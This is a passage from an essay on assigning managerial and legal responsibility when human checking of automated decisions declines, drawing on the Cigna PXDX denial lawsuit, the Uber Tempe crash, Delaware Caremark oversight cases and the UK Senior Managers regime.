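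Cigna also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial, which meant that appeals would not reveal errors in the other 95% of denials. In May 2023, a committee of the House of Representatives asked the company for documents. ProPublica reported that the committee's chair pointed to a different kind of Cigna denial, refusals to authorize treatment under private Medicare plans, where about 80% of appealed decisions were overturned. Cigna's leaders had notice of the criticism from the time of that request at the latest.

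Patients in California sued Cigna in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that their complaint used the 1.2-second average to argue that Cigna had not given claims the thorough, fair and objective review that state rules require. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs said Cigna had denied thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review".

Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss at the end of March 2025. He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). A claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members survived. The plan said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Drozd held that Cigna's reading conflicted with this plain language because it would let an algorithm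 decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

That reasoning depends on what the plan promised and hardly at all on how long each review took. A doctor who spent a minute on each denial without seeing the patient's file would presumably have the same problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue, in discussing weapons, that a person who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on does not have meaningful control.

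The records also helped Cigna. Three plaintiffs dropped out of this part of the case because a Cigna medical officer swore that PXDX had not processed their claims, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. The 1.2-second average does not show how Cigna handled claims that went through another process. A log that identifies each case can protect an organization from unfounded complaints, and managers may find this a more persuasive reason to keep one than fairness to claimants.

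Another plaintiff left the case on August 12, 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs (*Joint Stipulation* (2026)). By later that month, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were giving evidence for this case and a similar one in Connecticut. In *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the plaintiffs may represent a larger class of patients. The trial is set for November 30, 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica counted. Until then, the ruling shows only that the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, could amount to a breach of duty.

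### Arbitrary thresholds and hindsight

A manager might object that responsibility should not depend on where an alarm is set, since one that sounds at a score of 4 could as easily have been set to sound at 5. It would be odd to blame the head of claims at a catch rate of 50% but not at 51%.

The threshold only determines when the office must send the head a report. The head is responsible because of the information in the report, and someone who reads that the catch rate has fallen to 51% knows nearly as much as someone who reads 50%. The report should therefore always include the figures. If it recorded only that no alarm had sounded, the head could treat the threshold as permission to let checking decline until one did. Whoever sets the threshold also makes a decision, and should have to defend choosing a level at which the alarm almost never sounds.

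Hindsight is a more serious difficulty. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of obscure historical events. Those who learned how an event had ended gave higher estimates of how likely that ending had been than people who had not been told. Similarly, anyone who reads Miller's email today knows that a pedestrian died five days later, so his request for a second operator looks like the only sentence that mattered, but his readers at the time may have seen it as one complaint among many.

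A dated record keeps later knowledge out of the file, but the investigator still knows the outcome. The office could therefore show the May 3 report to managers elsewhere without telling them what happened next. It would mix in reports from occasions when nothing went wrong and ask the managers what they would do about each. If most of them would have left the quota alone, the head's inaction was at least normal.

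The office should also keep records of false alarms. If the head received 12 alarms in a year and 10 turned out to come from unusually hard planted cases, setting the thirteenth aside for a week is a much smaller fault than ignoring the only alarm in five years. Uber recorded only the checks that found an infraction, which makes this comparison impossible and could mislead in either direction.

### Many hands and the nearest person

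In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. The same problem arises when human checking of AI output declines. If the decline lets through 30 extra errors a month and ten caseworkers share the work equally, each accounts for three. The vendor, the trainer and the screen's designer each contribute a little too.

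Notice changes how much blame falls on the head of claims, who could have prevented a large part of all 30 errors because the quota applies to everyone. If the head and the vendor each knew enough and could each have prevented the same loss, both can be fully to blame for it, even if a court splits the damages between them.

The reply works only if the notice reaches a specific person. Miller wrote to seven people, and each could have assumed that another would respond. If the quality officer sends the May 3 report to a list, the office will have the problem of many hands again at the next level up.

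Some arrangements make attribution harder, however carefully the office addresses its reports. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems in which a person can only let the machine proceed or stop it from systems in which the person and the machine pass the work back and forth. Results from the second kind are easier to explain, but responsibility for them is harder to assign. A caseworker who asks an AI system ten questions about a claim may reach a better decision, but if that decision is wrong, it may be unclear whether the mistake was the caseworker's or the system's.

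In a 2014 article, Thompson later proposed making particular people responsible in advance for designing processes that prevent failures, instead of concentrating on who contributed what to the last failure. Naming a recipient for drift reports is a modest example. That person would have been responsible for finding out who caused the February errors, although having a named recipient would not by itself have identified the cause.

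When responsibility is unclear, people tend to assign it to the person closest to the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls that person a moral crumple zone, because the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Chiodo and colleagues add that this can keep a faulty system in use, because everyone believes the operator was at fault.

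The Tempe prosecution looks like an imperfect example of Elish's concept, which concerns people who take the blame for something they had little power to control, because Vasquez could have watched the road. The outcome does fit, since she has a criminal record and the people who left her alone in the car do not. A caseworker who misses an error after a year of spending four minutes per claim is a much clearer example.

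A detailed log could make investigators more likely to blame only the caseworker. Caseworker 17's code is on every confirmation, while the head of claims appears in a few lines of a different file. An investigator who starts from the lost claim will find the caseworker's code first and may stop there. The office can reduce this risk by requiring anyone investigating a missed error to examine the log of quotas, alarms and replies before making any finding about a caseworker.

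Managers can also pass notice down to their staff. Suppose the head of claims forwards the May 3 report to the caseworkers and asks them to be more careful. The caseworkers now know about the decline, and the head can claim to have acted. But the quota is still four minutes, and only the head can change it. Under the argument from notice, a warning counts against people only to the extent that they can act on it, so forwarding the report leaves the head about as responsible as before.

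The same protection should apply to the head. If a director who sets the budget refuses to pay for more staff, the head could be blamed for the director's decision. Once the head writes to the director, say on May 5, that the office must either have more caseworkers or suspend the system, the director is accountable from then on. The head is still responsible for whatever the head could control, such as which claims go first.

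### Choosing not to measure

If a report can make a manager responsible, the manager has a reason not to want one. The head of claims could cancel the planted cases to save time, have the chart updated only once a year, or ask to hear the results only in conversation. Together, these changes would weaken oversight and leave less evidence of the problem on file. This is the most serious objection because it suggests that attribution can undermine detection.

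Philosophically, responsibility can trace back to a decision not to find out. A manager who cancels the planted cases, knowing that they are the only measure of missed errors, can foresee that errors will go unnoticed. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, American criminal law similarly treats people who strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it much like people who know it. But a manager who never thought of measuring anything has not avoided knowledge in this sense, and may never have made a decision that anyone could date.

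Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, deals with that gap by imposing on directors a duty to find out. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, the state's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about whether the company is obeying the law. The state's supreme court later said that directors fail in this duty if they set up no such system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore the information it provides, including red flags.

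For two decades, shareholders' claims that directors had failed to oversee their company hardly ever survived a motion to dismiss, but one did in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream, and the directors had apparently made no effort to monitor it.

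Two years later, the Court of Chancery allowed a claim to proceed against Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring aircraft safety before the first crash, in October 2018, and then treated that crash as a public relations problem instead of a warning. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. In 2023, the same court held in a case about McDonald's that officers, as well as directors, have a duty of oversight within their own areas. That might include an executive like the head of claims.

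Under these rules, directors take a risk whether they avoid information or ignore it. If a company's main business is an AI system that people must supervise, shareholders could argue that the quality of that supervision is as essential to the company as food safety was to Blue Bell.

This protection is limited, though. Plaintiffs have to show bad faith, not just poor judgment. In *Marchand* and the Boeing case, the courts decided only that the claims could go forward, not that the directors had failed. The directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so people who lost money or relatives cannot enforce it for themselves. A board may also satisfy a court by receiving a one-page quarterly report on "AI oversight" that omits the catch rate.

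British financial regulation comes closer to satisfying the argument from notice because it identifies the responsible person beforehand. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed a financial crisis that caused large losses but for which very few executives were held responsible. It took effect for banks in March 2016 and for most other financial firms in December 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalize the manager for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Firms must also certify every year that other staff who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

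The test of reasonable steps largely prevents managers from escaping responsibility through deliberate ignorance. A manager who never asked how many errors the reviewers miss would have to argue that a reasonable manager would not have asked either. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed 2018 move to a new computer system that locked customers out of their accounts. He had relied on a supplier's assurances that the system was ready without checking them well enough. A benefits office that trusts its vendor's word about error rates does something similar.

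Such penalties are rare. In the best-known other case, the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Supporters of the regime argue that few cases should be necessary because managers look after an area better when they have to sign for it. In a 2020 evaluation, the Prudential Regulation Authority reported that most firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved conduct. This is weak support, since firms have reasons to give their regulator favourable answers.

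In July 2025, the Treasury and the regulators proposed to lighten the regime. The Treasury wanted to halve the regime's administrative burden, in part by taking the certification rules out of statute and requiring official approval in advance for fewer roles. The statements of responsibilities and the test of reasonable steps matter more for tracing responsibility than advance approval does. An office outside finance could copy both without waiting for a law, although no regulator would enforce them.

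### Legal liability and moral blame

Lawyers and philosophers may correctly draw different conclusions about responsibility from the same file. The NTSB investigates causes to prevent accidents and does not assign fault, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Its finding that Uber's oversight contributed to the crash is good evidence for a moral judgment, but a plaintiff would have had to prove that contribution with other evidence.

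Criminal liability usually requires more than blame does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that it tends to require knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, whereas some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection. Polk's letter therefore does not clear Uber's managers of moral blame. It applied the criminal standard to the corporation and did not discuss whether particular people had made bad decisions.

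In other cases, less has to be proved. An employer generally has to pay for harm that its staff negligently cause at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, but such a settlement doesn't establish that anyone was to blame.

Legal liability and blame can also differ because of the standard of proof. In an ordinary civil case, a claimant has to show that a breach of duty more likely than not caused the loss. By the formula for missed errors, the miss rate must have more than doubled. If it rose from 20% to 50%, a claimant in the benefits office case could argue that there is a 60% chance the rise caused the loss. If it rose from 20% to 35%, the chance would be 43%, and each claimant could fail in court for lack of other evidence, although the decline had clearly cost many of them money. The head of claims would be to blame for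 tolerating the decline in either case.

Moral judgment can also depend on reasons that a rule ignores, such as concern for the people who would wait longer for a decision. That concern would count for little if the head had never weighed it against the errors. A written reply to the May 3 report would show whether the head had done so, at least if the head wrote it at the time.

### If nobody received notice

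Sometimes no decision point exists. For example, an office may never have planted a test case or received a written warning, while its caseworkers' checking drifted for two years under a manager who sincerely believed a name on every decision meant someone had checked it. Under the argument from notice, nobody is to blame for the errors.

Philosophers who hold a capacity view would disagree, because they think a person can be blamed without having made an earlier choice. The manager was able to wonder whether caseworkers were still reading the files, and had two years of opportunities to do so. By the same reasoning, Uber's managers could be blamed even if Miller had never written his email, since they knew about the phone violations and had cameras in the cars.

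The view needs a standard for what a manager should have noticed, and setting it takes a different kind of record. If similar offices measure their catch rates, or the vendor's manual warns that reviewers become less attentive, it is fair to expect the thought to have occurred to this manager. That expectation would be harsh in the first office ever to use such a system. One version of the view also requires people to be aware of the risk of a lapse and to know how to prevent it. On that version, a single training session on automation bias could determine whether someone is responsible.

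If blame depends on capacity, caseworkers become less blameworthy the longer they drift, because their skill at catching errors fades with disuse. The manager does not become less blameworthy in the same way, because asking how many errors get through doesn't take a skill that fades, and the manager had another chance to ask in each month that passed without incident.

A skeptic such as Gideon Rosen would still excuse the manager, because the manager never knowingly did anything wrong. The claimants have lost money either way, and the office can reopen their claims and repay them without finding anyone to blame. It can also appoint someone to receive the next report.
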